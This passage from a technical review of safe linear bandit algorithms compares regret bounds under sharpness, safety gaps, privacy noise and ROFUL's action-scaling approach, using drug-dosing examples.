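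The bound on the regret from exploration uses the worst case for every random round. The rewards of any two actions differ by at most $2M\sqrt n\,S$, so $T'$ random rounds add at most $2M\sqrt n\,S\,T'$ to the regret.

If a cube of half-width $\Delta$ around an action's true response fits inside $E$, then all the responses that the learner considers possible for this action lie in $E$, and the action belongs to the pessimistic set. The learner can therefore choose an action for every point in the shrunk set of $Y$. One of these points lies within $\mathrm{Sharp}_Y(\Delta)$ of the best response, so caution lowers the best available reward by at most $M\,\mathrm{Sharp}_Y(\Delta)$. The learner picks the action and candidate matrix with the highest predicted reward. Since the true matrix is one of the candidates, this prediction is at least the reward at that point.

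The elliptical potential lemma bounds the regret due to learning, as in the scalar model, with an extra factor of $\sqrt n$ because the response has $n$ components.

The bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. One $\delta$ covers the chance that the true matrix falls outside the confidence set at some point, and the other covers unlucky draws during exploration. Unlucky draws reduce reward but do not affect safety, because the confidence sets stay valid whatever actions the learner has played.

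The theorem also requires $\Delta\le H$, since otherwise the shrunk set is empty and there is no nearby point to compare with. The learner must therefore know $H$, or a lower bound on it, when it chooses $T'$. If the available actions can produce every response in $E$, the learner can calculate $H$ from $E$.

This condition can be hard to meet. Suppose the clinic gives two drugs, measures doses as changes from the current treatment, and accepts responses in a square that reaches 0.5 to each side of zero. With $S=2$, changes of length up to 0.25 are certain to be safe, so $r=0.25$ and $\mu$ is about 0.008. Let the noise scale be 0.6, with $\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million patients. Then $\beta_T$ is about 5.6. If $T'=T^{2/3}=10{,}000$, the formula gives a margin of about 1.8, far more than the 0.5 the square allows. Reducing the margin to 0.5 requires about 126,000 random rounds. $T^{2/3}$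 exceeds the required number only when $T$ is above roughly 50 million, so the exponents apply only beyond that point.

### Why the reachable responses matter

The bound depends on more than the sharpness of $E$, even though $E$ contains all the safety limits. The learner has to reach its fallback response with an available action, and the nearest point of the shrunk $E$ may be out of reach. In the earlier example of a 20-degree corner at the edge of the action set, the shrunk $E$ begins only $\Delta$ from the tip, but its nearest reachable point is $2.9\Delta$ away.

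The action set can also change the exponent. Suppose the response equals the dose pair, and the available doses form a disk of radius 1 centred at the origin. Let $E$ be a large square with a round hole of radius 0.25 centred at $(0.75,0)$, so that the edge of the hole touches the edge of the disk at $(1,0)$. Neither $E$ nor the disk has a cusp, but the set of reachable responses in $E$ has two at $(1,0)$, one on each side of the hole.

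Suppose $(1,0)$ is the best response and, for simplicity, the margin is round. At $\Delta=0.01$, the shrunk $E$ contains the point $(1.01,0)$, which is 0.01 away, but no available dose produces it. The nearest reachable point is about 0.08 away. At $\Delta=0.0001$, the distances are 0.0001 and about 0.008. Reducing $\Delta$ by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the distance to the shrunk $E$ by a factor of 100 but the distance to its reachable part by a factor of only 10, as for the cusp with $p=2$.

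If the reward falls steadily with distance from $(1,0)$, the learner loses the whole 0.08. If the reward is the first component of the response, the learner loses only about 0.003, because the step to the nearest reachable point is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the reward increases. The theorem multiplies the distance by $M$ in both cases, regardless of direction.

The intersection of two convex sets is convex, so the reachable responses cannot have cusps when $E$ and the action set are both convex. In that case, the action set affects only the constant in front of $\Delta$.

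### The balance between exploration and caution

Suppose the sharpness of $Y$ is at most $C\Delta^q$ for small $\Delta$, where $q$ lies between 0 and 1. A convex region has $q=1$, and the cusp $|y|\le x^p$ has $q=1/p$. Hutchinson and colleagues state a rate only for $q=1$, and the general formula below is plain arithmetic on their theorem. Since $\Delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$, leaving out constants and logarithms gives

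$$R_T\;\lesssim\;T'+T\,(T')^{-q/2}+\sqrt T .$$

More exploration raises $T'$, the cost of exploration, and lowers $T(T')^{-q/2}$, the cost of caution. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$1=\frac q2\,T\,(T')^{-q/2-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T'\ \text{is of order}\ T^{2/(2+q)} .$$

At that length the two costs have the same order, which is also the order of the whole bound:

$$R_T\;\lesssim\;T^{2/(2+q)} .$$

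For $q=1$ this is $T^{2/3}$, which Hutchinson and colleagues give as a corollary for polytope-sharp regions. For a cusp with $q=1/2$ it is $T^{4/5}$. The table again omits constants and logarithms.

| Reachable responses | $q$ | Regret bound | Bound at $T=10^6$ | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex region | 1 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | $10^6$ |
| Cusp, $p=2$ | 1/2 | $T^{4/5}$ | 63,000 | $10^{10}$ |
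| Cusp, $p=3$ | 1/3 | $T^{6/7}$ | 139,000 | $10^{14}$ |
| Disk with a thin hair | 0 | $T$ | 1,000,000 | never |

The gap in the definition of polytope-sharp regions also affects the corollary. For the square with infinitely many crowded spikes, the theorem gives a regret bound of $T^{6/7}$ at best. The corollary holds for convex regions, which the gap does not affect.

A learner has to fix $T'$ in advance, and it may not know $q$, because the reachable responses depend on the unknown $\Theta$. If it uses $T'=T^{2/3}$ in a region with $q=1/2$, the bound becomes $T^{5/6}$ instead of $T^{4/5}$. In general this choice gives $T^{1-q/3}$, which is sublinear for every positive $q$. A learner that instead chooses $T'=T^{4/5}$ in case the region has a cusp incurs the regret from that much exploration even if the region turns out to be convex.

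Among convex regions, shape affects the regret bound through the constant $C$. With $T'=T^{2/3}$, the regret from caution is proportional to $C$. If the learner knows $C$ and sets $T'$ in proportion to $(CT)^{2/3}$, the whole bound grows only as $C^{2/3}$. A 20-degree corner recedes about four times as far as a right-angled one, which makes the regret from caution about four times as high with the fixed $T'$, but the whole bound only about 2.6 times as high with the tuned $T'$.

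However blunt the region is, the sharpness argument cannot give a better rate than $T^{2/3}$ when the best response lies on the boundary, because every edge point recedes by at least $\Delta$. The formula would give $\sqrt T$ for $q=2$, but this requires a region that recedes by only the square of the margin, and no such region exists.

That limit comes from the proof. The theorem gives upper bounds for one algorithm, which may do better than its bound, so it doesn't show that every safe learner must incur $T^{2/3}$ regret on a convex region or $T^{4/5}$ regret on a region with a cusp. After round $T'$ the learner keeps collecting data, often from actions close to the best one, and its margin there keeps shrinking. But the proof uses the margin from the end of the exploration phase for all remaining rounds, because the later actions might leave some direction untested. Later algorithms for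 convex regions do use the data from the actions they play, through a scaling argument, and reach $\sqrt T$ regret.

The bound also depends on the reward only through the constant $M$. Some reward functions are flat at a boundary optimum, so moving a distance $s$ away loses only about $s^2$. In a convex region, the loss per round would then be of order $\Delta^2$, or $1/T'$, and the same balance would give regret of order $\sqrt T$. A linear reward is never flat in this way unless it is constant.

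### A simulation with three diamonds

Hutchinson and colleagues ran the algorithm on the three stretched diamonds described earlier. Actions and responses both have three dimensions ($n=d=3$), and the available actions can produce every response in $E$. The reward is the first component of the response, so the best response is at the tip. Calculated from its definition as the largest condition number among the constraints, $K$ is about 2.0, 3.0 and 4.4 for the three diamonds.

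For each diamond, they averaged six runs of 1,000 rounds, with random exploration in the first 100 rounds. They drew the entries of $\Theta$ uniformly between $-1$ and 1 and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. They plotted the regret accumulated after exploration, with 95% confidence intervals, and interpreted the curves as some support for sublinear regret and as a sign that sharpness affects regret.

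The experiment cannot test the exponent because the simulation has only one horizon. The exponent describes how total regret changes as the horizon grows, with a new $T'$ for each horizon. The curves also leave out the regret from the random rounds, which is one of the two terms balanced to get $T^{2/3}$.

The test also does not isolate sharpness, because the diamonds differ in length as well as angle. The best response is worth 10 in the shortest diamond and 30 in the longest, so the longest has more reward to lose. The action that produces the response at the tip is also three times as long in the longest diamond. Confidence widths grow in proportion to the length of the action, so for the same data, the box of possible responses at the tip is three times as large. For equal margins, the tip of the longest diamond recedes about 2.3 times as far as the tip of the shortest. The difference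 in length adds another factor of 3 that is unrelated to the angle of the corner. A cleaner test would keep the tip at the same distance from the origin and change only the angle.

The noise was so small that it added only about 0.008 to the confidence radius, while the allowance for the penalty $\lambda$ added about 0.5 for a typical draw of $\Theta$. Nearly all of the caution in these runs therefore came from that allowance. The runs share one matrix and differ only in their random draws, so the confidence intervals are a poor guide to how the result would change with another matrix.

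The program also simplified the optimistic step by replacing each ellipsoid with a larger set that has finitely many corners, so that for a linear reward it could check the corners one by one. The runs therefore test a more conservative version of the algorithm in the theorem.

### Adding noise for privacy

Zibaie and colleagues apply the same balance to their agents, who add noise to the readings they share with the coordinator. They measure the resulting protection by local differential privacy, which has two parameters, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Take any two possible true readings and any set of values that the agent might share. The probability of sharing a value from that set under one reading may be at most $e^\epsilon$ times the probability under the other, plus $\delta$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means more privacy. For readings between $-1$ and 1, Zibaie and colleagues use normal noise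 with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac2\epsilon\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} ,$$

so halving $\epsilon$ doubles the noise.

The algorithm has the same two phases as before, with a separate confidence set for each agent. If the natural noise has scale $\rho$ and the independent added noise has scale $\sigma$, their combined scale is $\sqrt{\rho^2+\sigma^2}$, which replaces $\rho$ in the confidence radius. The safe set does not change, but uncertainty about each agent's response grows, so the coordinator has to keep a larger margin. The regret bound has the same three parts as Hutchinson and colleagues' bound. It uses the sharpness of the rescaled safe set, multiplied by the largest confidence radius among the agents.

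Privacy noise leaves the exponent unchanged. For a simplex, Zibaie and colleagues obtain a bound of order $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$. The length of their exploration phase is proportional to $(\beta T)^{2/3}$, where $\beta$ is the largest confidence radius, so more noise leads to more exploration. If they instead set the length to $T'=T^{2/3}$, the logarithmic factor would be $(\log T)^{1/2}$.

The bound grows with the noise level to the same power, $2/3$. When the added noise dominates, halving every agent's $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by $2^{2/3}$, or about 1.6. Stricter privacy therefore doesn't change the growth rate, but reaching the same average loss per round takes four times as many rounds, because average loss falls like $T^{-1/3}$.

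The shape of the safe set has less weight in this bound than the theory might suggest. Its leading constant is proportional to

$$\frac{2S\sqrt m}{\mu}+\sqrt{m(4m-3)}$$

for $m$ agents whose noise matches the room that the simplex leaves them. The fraction comes from exploration and the square root from sharpness. With two agents, two-dimensional actions, $S=1$ and a known-safe ball of radius 0.25, the guaranteed $\mu$ is about 0.004. The exploration part is then about 720 and the sharpness part about 3.2. A simplex with corners ten times as sharp would raise the total by only about 4%. The choice of $T'$ causes this imbalance, because it gives exploration far more rounds than the constants justify. A shorter random phase with the same exponent would lower the bound and make the shape count for more.

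This also limits the earlier result on privacy levels, which matches each agent's noise to its room $c_m$. The regret budget in that result applies to the upper bound on regret, not the regret itself. A tighter analysis of the current algorithm, or an algorithm with lower regret, could allow more privacy.

A simulation by Zibaie and colleagues gives the allocation some independent support. Three agents shared a simplex whose $c_m$ were in the ratio $4:1:2$, over 30,000 rounds with almost no natural noise. The researchers tried all six ways of assigning the agents noise levels in the ratio $4:2:1$, and repeated the runs with the best response at each of the three outer corners. Average regret across the three corners was lowest for the allocation that matched noise to room and highest for its exact reverse.

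But these runs had very weak privacy. They used $\epsilon=2$ and $\delta=0.9$, and a $\delta$ that close to 1 permits almost any leak. With a more usual $\delta$ of 0.00001, the formula gives about six times as much noise. The regret bound scales with the $2/3$ power of the noise, so it would be about 3.3 times as high.

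## When the best action lies strictly inside the region

The bounds so far include regret from caution in every round, because they allow for a best action on the edge of the safe region. If the best action lies strictly inside the region, this regret can end. Once the learner's uncertainty is smaller than the distance from the best action to the edge, that action enters the pessimistic set and the learner can play it.

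Amani and colleagues measure the room by the safety gap, the slack left in the constraint at the best safe action. In the notation of the scalar model it is

$$\gamma = b-a\cdot x_* ,$$

which is zero when the best action lies exactly on the limit. The gap is an amount of toxicity, not a distance between doses. Suppose the one-drug clinic has a toxicity limit of 0.5 and a slope of 1, and a house rule caps the dose at 0.4. The best dose is then 0.4 and the gap is 0.1.

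In Amani and colleagues' model, $a=B^\top\theta$ for the known matrix $B$, so observed rewards alone are enough to estimate $a$. To keep the formulas short, let $B$ have norm 1 and actions have length at most 1.

### How slack ends the cost of caution

After its $T'$ random rounds, Safe-LUCB can play $x_*$ once the estimated toxicity of $x_*$ plus the margin of error is at most $b$. In the worst case, the estimate is too high by the full margin, so this sum exceeds the true toxicity by two margins, which equal one confidence width. $x_*$ is therefore sure to meet this condition once its confidence width is at most $\gamma$.

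After the random rounds, no width exceeds $\Delta=2\beta_T/\sqrt{\lambda+\mu T'/2}$, the margin from the previous section, where $\mu$ is the expected gain in information per round in the least explored direction. Requiring $\Delta\le\gamma$ and solving for $T'$ gives Lemma 2 of Amani and colleagues:

$$T'\;\ge\;\frac{8\beta_T^2}{\mu\gamma^2}-\frac{2\lambda}{\mu} .$$

As before, $T'$ must also be at least $(8/\mu)\log(d/\delta)$. Half the gap requires about four times as many random rounds.

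From then on the cost of caution is zero or negative, as in a problem without a limit. Theorem 2 adds up what remains, for rewards between $-1$ and 1:

$$R_T\;\le\;2T'+2\beta_T\sqrt{2d(T-T')\log\frac{2T}{d(\mu T'+2\lambda)}} .$$

For a fixed gap, $T'$ grows only like $\log T$, through $\beta_T^2$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this growth in $T$ by more than logarithmic factors, because the known lower bounds for linear bandits without safety constraints are also of order $\sqrt T$.

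Slack does not help a learner that never collects data in the direction of the best action. Amani and colleagues show this in a 100,000-round simulation where the actions form a square and the best action is one of its corners. Their parameters give a gap of about 3.2, several times the limit of 0.9. When the learner began with 1,054 random rounds, the pessimistic set contained the best action from the start of the second phase. Without those rounds, the set still excluded the best action after 50,000 rounds, and regret was much higher.

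### The price of a small or unknown gap

If the gap is zero, no amount of exploration guarantees that $x_*$ enters the pessimistic set. Theorem 3 uses a scaled-down copy of $x_*$ instead. Scaling an action towards zero lowers its toxicity in proportion, and the proof shows that the learner has to give up at most a fraction $\Delta/b$ of the best action. The regret bound gains a third term:

$$R_T\;\le\;2T'+(T-T')\frac{\Delta}{b}+\text{cost of learning}.$$

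The choice of $T'$ again balances exploration against exploitation, and the best choice gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. The bound also holds when the gap is positive but unknown, and the same proof then bounds the loss from caution by $(\Delta-\gamma)/b$ per round, or zero if $\gamma$ exceeds $\Delta$. A learner that assumes a zero gap can therefore benefit from slack in the second phase, but it has already incurred the regret from about $T^{2/3}$ random rounds.

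When is a known gap large enough to matter? Leaving out constants and logarithms, using the gap costs $1/\gamma^2$ random rounds, while assuming a zero gap costs $T^{2/3}$. The first is smaller only if

$$\gamma>T^{-1/3} .$$

At $T=1{,}000{,}000$, this threshold is 0.01.

| Gap $\gamma$ | Random rounds, $1/\gamma^2$ | Regret using the gap, $1/\gamma^2+\sqrt T$ | Regret assuming a zero gap, $T^{2/3}$ |
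|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.03 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.003 | 111,000 | 112,000 | 10,000 |

A gap just above the threshold gives regret well above $\sqrt T$, because most of the regret still comes from exploration. The regret from exploration drops below $\sqrt T$ only when the gap $\gamma$ exceeds $T^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.03 here. A gap of 0.01 starts to help after a million rounds but gives regret of order $\sqrt T$ only after 100 million.

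The constants greatly affect the threshold. In a trial with two drugs, a toxicity limit of 0.5, $S=2$, noise of scale 0.6, $\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million patients, random doses of length 0.25 give $\mu\approx0.031$, and $\beta_T$ is about 5.5. Lemma 2 then requires about $7{,}700/\gamma^2$ random rounds, which is 85,000 patients for a gap of 0.3 and 770,000 for a gap of 0.1. When the full bounds of the two theorems are compared, knowing the gap improves the regret bound only if the gap is above about 0.15, nearly a third of the toxicity limit. The threshold would fall to 0.01 only for a trial with more than three billion patients.

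Amani and colleagues left open whether a better rate than $T^{2/3}$ is possible when the gap is zero. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) then proved regret of order $\sqrt T$ without requiring a positive gap, for a learner that also observes a noisy constraint value. The proof also applies to the Safe-LUCB model when $B$ is the identity matrix, because each reward observation is then also a constraint observation.

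### Estimating the gap along the way

A clinic will rarely know its gap in advance, so Amani and colleagues propose a variant, GSLUCB, that estimates the gap during the random phase. It initially sets the phase to the long length given by Theorem 3 for a zero gap. After each round, it computes a lower confidence bound on the gap and puts it into the formula in Lemma 2 to recalculate the length. The random phase ends once the number of rounds played reaches this length.

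To get the lower bound, the learner finds the best safe action under each parameter vector in the confidence set and takes the smallest of the resulting gaps. The bound stays at zero as long as the confidence set contains any vector under which the best safe action lies on the limit. The bound is also hard to compute in general, and the paper gives a practical method only for finitely many actions.

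They tested that case on 20 random problems, each with 15 four-dimensional actions, five of which were known to be safe from the start, and averaged the results. GSLUCB had much lower regret than Safe-LUCB with an assumed gap of zero, and its average regret per round approached that of Safe-LUCB with the true gap. But the test included only problems with a positive gap. A positive gap is usual with 15 randomly drawn actions, because the best safe one almost never lies exactly on the limit, but a gap of zero is common with a continuous range of doses.

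Amani and colleagues do not analyze GSLUCB's regret separately. They claim only that its worst-case regret matches Safe-LUCB's $T^{2/3}$ rate, because its random phase is never longer than Safe-LUCB's. To prove a $\sqrt T$ bound, they would have to show that the lower bound on the gap rises soon enough, which they do not attempt.

### How often the best action has slack

A linear reward always puts the best action $x_*$ on the boundary of the feasible region. As Hutchinson and colleagues explain in their paper on directional optimism, if the learner could lengthen $x_*$ and stay inside the region, the longer action would earn more. The unknown limit forms part of that boundary, and the known edge of the action set forms the rest. The gap is positive only if the learner reaches the known edge before the unknown limit, as with the house rule in the one-drug clinic.

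When the action set is convex, a positive gap also means that the unknown limit does not lower the best achievable reward. Suppose that $x_*$ had slack and that some forbidden action $y$ would earn more. A short step from $x_*$ towards $y$ would then be safe and earn more than $x_*$, which contradicts the choice of $x_*$. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar argument for policies with a cost budget: if the budget constraint affects the optimum, the optimal policy spends the whole budget. On convex action sets, Theorem 2 therefore covers exactly the problems where someone who knew all the parameters could ignore the safety limit. The learner, who doesn't know them, still has to respect the limit while exploring.

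Whether the gap is positive depends heavily on the problem. Suppose the available dose pairs fill a disk of radius 1, $a$ has length 1, and the limit is 0.5. Without the limit, the best dose pair has length 1 and points in the direction of $\theta$, so its toxicity is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $a$. The gap is positive if that angle is more than 60 degrees. If the direction of $\theta$ is random, this has probability 2/3. If both drugs raise both benefit and toxicity, with the two directions drawn independently and uniformly from the positive quadrant, the probability falls to 1/9. Toxicity limits tend to bind because the most beneficial doses are often also the most toxic.

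Small positive gaps are rare in this example. When $\theta$ points in a random direction, the gap lies between 0 and 0.01 in about 0.4% of cases and between 0 and 0.15 in about 5%. Whether there is a gap usually matters more than its exact size.

### The same assumption in Gaussian-process methods

If the reward is not linear, the best action can lie inside the region even when no known limit keeps it there. For example, a drug's benefit might peak at a moderate dose and then decline. Researchers often model such curves with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two actions are correlated, and so how smooth the functions are. After some readings, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation for each action. The learner uses these to build a pessimistic set, much as in the linear case. *A Decade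 of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes safe sets based on confidence bounds, introduced in 2015, as the most popular approach in safe Bayesian optimization.

Hutchinson and colleagues observe that work of this kind typically assumes a constraint that is not tight at the best action. *Bayes-Split-Edge* (Safaeipour, Chakareski and Hashemi, 2025) is a recent example. It chooses how a mobile device and a server should share the layers of a neural network, and how much power the device should transmit with, under limits on energy and delay. Its $\sqrt T$-type regret bound assumes that the optimum is "well-separated from the boundary". The method penalizes violations instead of ruling them out, so it does not guarantee safety in every round. It also uses at most 20 evaluations, too few for the bound's growth rate to predict much about its regret.

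Other papers build the slack into the benchmark. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, extend Safe-LUCB to Gaussian processes and measure regret against the best action that satisfies the constraint with a margin of at least $\epsilon$. This benchmark therefore has a gap of at least $\epsilon$ by definition. The length of the random phase is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, as in Lemma 2, and after that phase the algorithm has the usual regret of a Gaussian-process bandit. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also guarantees optimality only relative to actions that the learner can reach while keeping a margin.

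If the best action lies strictly inside the safe region, it enters the pessimistic set after a finite exploration phase, and researchers can reuse the regret analysis for problems without a safety limit. The shape of the boundary near the optimum then does not affect how fast regret grows, because the learner only has to reduce its uncertainty below the best action's slack, whether that action is near a cusp or a flat face.

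However, regret measured against a benchmark with a margin can leave out a loss. Suppose the one-drug clinic has no house rule, so its best dose is 0.5, and benefit rises by 1 per unit of dose. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the benchmark dose is 0.49. A clinic that always gives 0.49 has zero regret by this measure, but over a million patients it loses 10,000 units of benefit compared with the true best dose. A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces this loss but lengthens exploration. The sum of $\epsilon T$ and $1/\epsilon^2$ is smallest when $\epsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$, and the sum is then again of order $T^{2/3}$.

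The theory can also require far longer exploration phases than those used in experiments. Amani and colleagues ran their Gaussian-process algorithm for 500 rounds with $\epsilon=0.01$ and noise of scale 0.1. With those values and a kernel with variance at most 1, their theorem would require more than 70,000 random rounds. In the experiment, they stopped exploring once the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest.

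Some problems allow guarantees without any margin. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, prove sublinear regret against the true best safe action when toxicity rises with one chosen variable, such as the dose of one drug, and a zero dose of that drug is always safe. They assume that toxicity rises with that dose at a rate of at least $L'$ and benefit at a rate of at most $L$. If uncertainty about toxicity forces the learner to leave slack $w$, the dose is at most $w/L'$ too low, and the lost benefit is at most $Lw/L'$. This loss shrinks with $w$, even when the best dose lies exactly on the limit. Losalka and Scarlett argue that such bounds on the two rates are unavoidable in general. If toxicity hardly changed with dose near the limit, a tiny error in toxicity could correspond to a large difference in dose.

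## Why convex regions allow √T regret

Moradipari and colleagues showed in 2019 that a learner can reach √T regret without a positive safety gap. Hutchinson and colleagues' paper on directional optimism later gave a short proof of this for its algorithm, ROFUL (restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits), which has no exploration phase.

The proof relies on the region containing the whole segment from a safe point to each of its points, and on all points close to that safe point also being safe. The learner can then move an action that might be unsafe along its segment toward the safe point until the action is certainly safe. The less uncertain the learner is about the action's safety, the shorter the move.

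### Shrinking an action until it is safe

In the scalar model the safe point is the zero action, whose toxicity is zero and whose slack is therefore the whole limit $b$. In each round ROFUL proposes an action and then scales it down. The proposal $\tilde x_t$ is the action in the optimistic set $O_t$ with the highest optimistic reward,

$$u_t(x)=\hat\theta_t\cdot x+\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

The learner then finds the largest factor $\alpha_t\le1$ for which $\alpha_t\tilde x_t$ is certainly safe, and plays $x_t=\alpha_t\tilde x_t$. An action is certainly safe if it lies in the pessimistic set or has length at most $b/S_a$. The action set is star-shaped, so it always contains the scaled action.

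How far does the learner have to scale down? Since the proposal lies in the optimistic set, the lowest plausible value of its toxicity is at most $b$. The highest plausible value exceeds the lowest by the confidence width $w_t(\tilde x_t)$, so it is at most $b+w_t(\tilde x_t)$. Scaling an action scales its highest plausible toxicity in the same proportion. The factor $b/(b+w_t(\tilde x_t))$ therefore brings it down to $b$ or less, and

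$$\alpha_t\ \ge\ \frac{b}{b+w_t(\tilde x_t)} .$$

This inequality still contains the width of the proposal, an action the learner may never play. Multiplying by the denominator gives $\alpha_t b+\alpha_t w_t(\tilde x_t)\ge b$. Confidence widths also scale with the action, so $\alpha_t w_t(\tilde x_t)$ is exactly $w_t(x_t)$, the width of the action the learner does play. Rearranging gives

$$1-\alpha_t\ \le\ \frac{w_t(x_t)}{b} .$$

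The fraction of the proposal that the learner gives up is at most the confidence width of the played action divided by the limit.

In the one-drug clinic, when the toxicity slope could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, ROFUL proposes a dose of 0.83 but the clinic gives 0.36, which is 57% less. The toxicity of the dose given is uncertain by about 0.29, which is 57% of the limit of 0.5, so the inequality holds with equality here. Once the margin on the slope falls to 0.04, ROFUL proposes 0.52 and the clinic gives 0.48, which is 8% less.

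### From widths to √T

The regret of a round is the reward difference between $x_*$ and the proposal plus the reward difference between the proposal and the played action.

As long as the confidence sets contain the truth, the best action $x_*$ lies in the optimistic set. The learner could have proposed it, so $u_t(\tilde x_t)$ is at least $\theta\cdot x_*$. The true reward of the proposal is at most $w_t(\tilde x_t)$ below its optimistic reward, so the first part is at most $w_t(\tilde x_t)=w_t(x_t)/\alpha_t$. Actions have length at most 1 and every action of length $b/S_a$ is certainly safe, so $\alpha_t$ is at least $b/S_a$. The first part is therefore at most $(S_a/b)\,w_t(x_t)$.

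The second part is $(1-\alpha_t)\,\theta\cdot\tilde x_t$, which is at most $\|\theta\|\,w_t(x_t)/b$. Adding the two parts gives

$$\theta\cdot(x_*-x_t)\ \le\ \frac{\|\theta\|+S_a}{b}\,w_t(x_t) .$$

The right-hand side contains only the width of an action that the learner played, so the elliptical potential lemma applies to the sum over all rounds. The result is Theorem 1 of Hutchinson and colleagues:

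$$R_T\ \le\ \frac{\|\theta\|+S_a}{b}\cdot2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this bound holds and every action chosen is safe. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T/b$. The action set and the limit may change from round to round, so a clinic could use a different limit for each patient.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study a dosing problem in which the learner chooses only the scale. Each patient arrives with a list of medical measurements, and the dose has a known effect $g$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies both benefit and toxicity. A zero dose is always safe. The limit $\tau$ applies to the toxicity that a patient actually experiences, not to the average, so the learner adds an allowance for noise. Let $U$ be the highest plausible toxicity at full dose, including this allowance,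 and $c$ the value that a learner who knew the parameters would use. If both exceed $\tau$, the learner can certify the effect $g=\tau/U$, while the best safe effect is $\tau/c$. The fraction given up is

$$\frac{U-c}{U}=\frac{g\,(U-c)}{\tau} ,$$

which is again the uncertainty at the chosen dose divided by the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove regret of order $d\sqrt T$ for their algorithm, where $d$ is the number of measurements.

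### Why this beats a separate exploration phase

In the explore-then-exploit analysis, the loss from caution depends on uncertainty about the best action. The learner might not play that action for a long time, so only the random phase is sure to reduce the uncertainty.

ROFUL's loss from caution depends on the uncertainty about the action it plays. When the learner scales a proposed action down a lot, the uncertainty about the played action is large, so playing it provides data in a direction where the learner has little. A large loss in one round therefore makes the same loss less likely in later rounds.

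A rough calculation for the one-drug clinic shows the difference. Suppose the benefit rises by 1 per unit of dose, the estimated slope equals the true one, and $\beta_t$ stays at 4.5. Over a million patients, a clinic that always gives the highest dose it can certify loses about 9,300 units of benefit. If it instead gives a dose of 0.25 to the first $T'$ patients and then keeps to the highest dose it can certify after those patients, it loses about 47,000 units, even with the best $T'$ of about 65,000.

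The algorithm in the sharpness paper reduces this loss by updating the margin after the random phase, but the random rounds still add regret. If the known-safe actions yield less reward than the best action by a fixed amount, $T^{2/3}$ random rounds alone add regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

Other methods use this property of the region without ROFUL's scaling rule. Pacchiano and colleagues' method chooses directly from the pessimistic set, with an enlarged confidence set for the reward. Hutchinson and colleagues adapt it to the scalar model by multiplying the bonus $\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ in the optimistic reward by $\kappa=1+2S_\theta/b$, where $S_\theta$ is the known bound on the length of $\theta$. Their proof scales down $x_*$, rather than a proposal, so that it lies in the pessimistic set. The larger bonus makes up for the reward lost by scaling, and the regret is again of order $d\sqrt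 T$.

They compared the two methods in simulations with 10 random directions and 30 trials per setting. ROFUL had lower average regret when they drew $b$ between 0.25 and 1. When they drew $b$ between 0.05 and 0.25, average regret was similar, but ROFUL's results varied more. ROFUL's advantage at large $b$ fits their explanation that the other method has to fix $\kappa$ in advance from worst-case bounds, whereas ROFUL's scaling factor depends on the data so far.

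### Several limits at once

Hutchinson and colleagues extend the argument to what they call linked convex constraints. The learner observes the $n$-component response $Ax$ with noise and must keep $Ax$ inside a known convex set $G$. They assume $G$ contains a ball of radius $r$ around zero. The learner must now fit a box of possible responses inside $G$, whereas in the scalar model it has to lower one number to the limit.

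The proposal $\tilde x_t$ comes from the optimistic set, which contains the actions whose box meets $G$, so at least one possible response to it, say $u$, lies in $G$. Every other possible response differs from $u$ by at most $w_t(\tilde x_t)$ in each component. The box therefore lies inside the cube of half-width $w_t(\tilde x_t)$, and so inside the ball of radius $\sqrt n\,w_t(\tilde x_t)$, centered at $u$.

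Now scale the action by $\alpha$. The centre of the ball moves to $\alpha u$, and its radius shrinks to $\alpha\sqrt n\,w_t(\tilde x_t)$. By the convexity argument that earlier gave the bound $(R/H)\Delta$ on sharpness, with zero as the centre, $G$ contains a ball of radius $(1-\alpha)r$ around $\alpha u$. The box of possible responses is sure to fit once

$$\alpha\sqrt n\,w_t(\tilde x_t)\le(1-\alpha)\,r ,$$

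which holds for $\alpha=r/(r+\sqrt n\,w_t(\tilde x_t))$. Multiplying out as before gives

$$1-\alpha_t\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt n\,w_t(x_t)}{r} .$$

A narrow corner affects the regret bound only if it leaves little room around zero compared with the distance from zero to the corner's tip, and the corner's angle has no separate effect.

The regret bound has the same form as in the scalar model:

$$R_T\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt n\,(S_\theta+S_A)}{r}\cdot2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)} ,$$

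where $S_A$ bounds the length of each row of $A$. In 30 simulated trials with a ball as the constraint set, the ratio of regret to $\sqrt t$ levelled off, as the bound predicts. Curved and polyhedral sets have the same rate here, and a closer look at corners and curvature can improve only the remaining factors.

### Where the $T^{2/3}$ rate comes from

The sharpness paper and the paper on directional optimism give different rates for convex regions. Could the difference come from their assumptions?

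| | Sharpness | Directional optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Known function of the response | Unknown linear function of the action |
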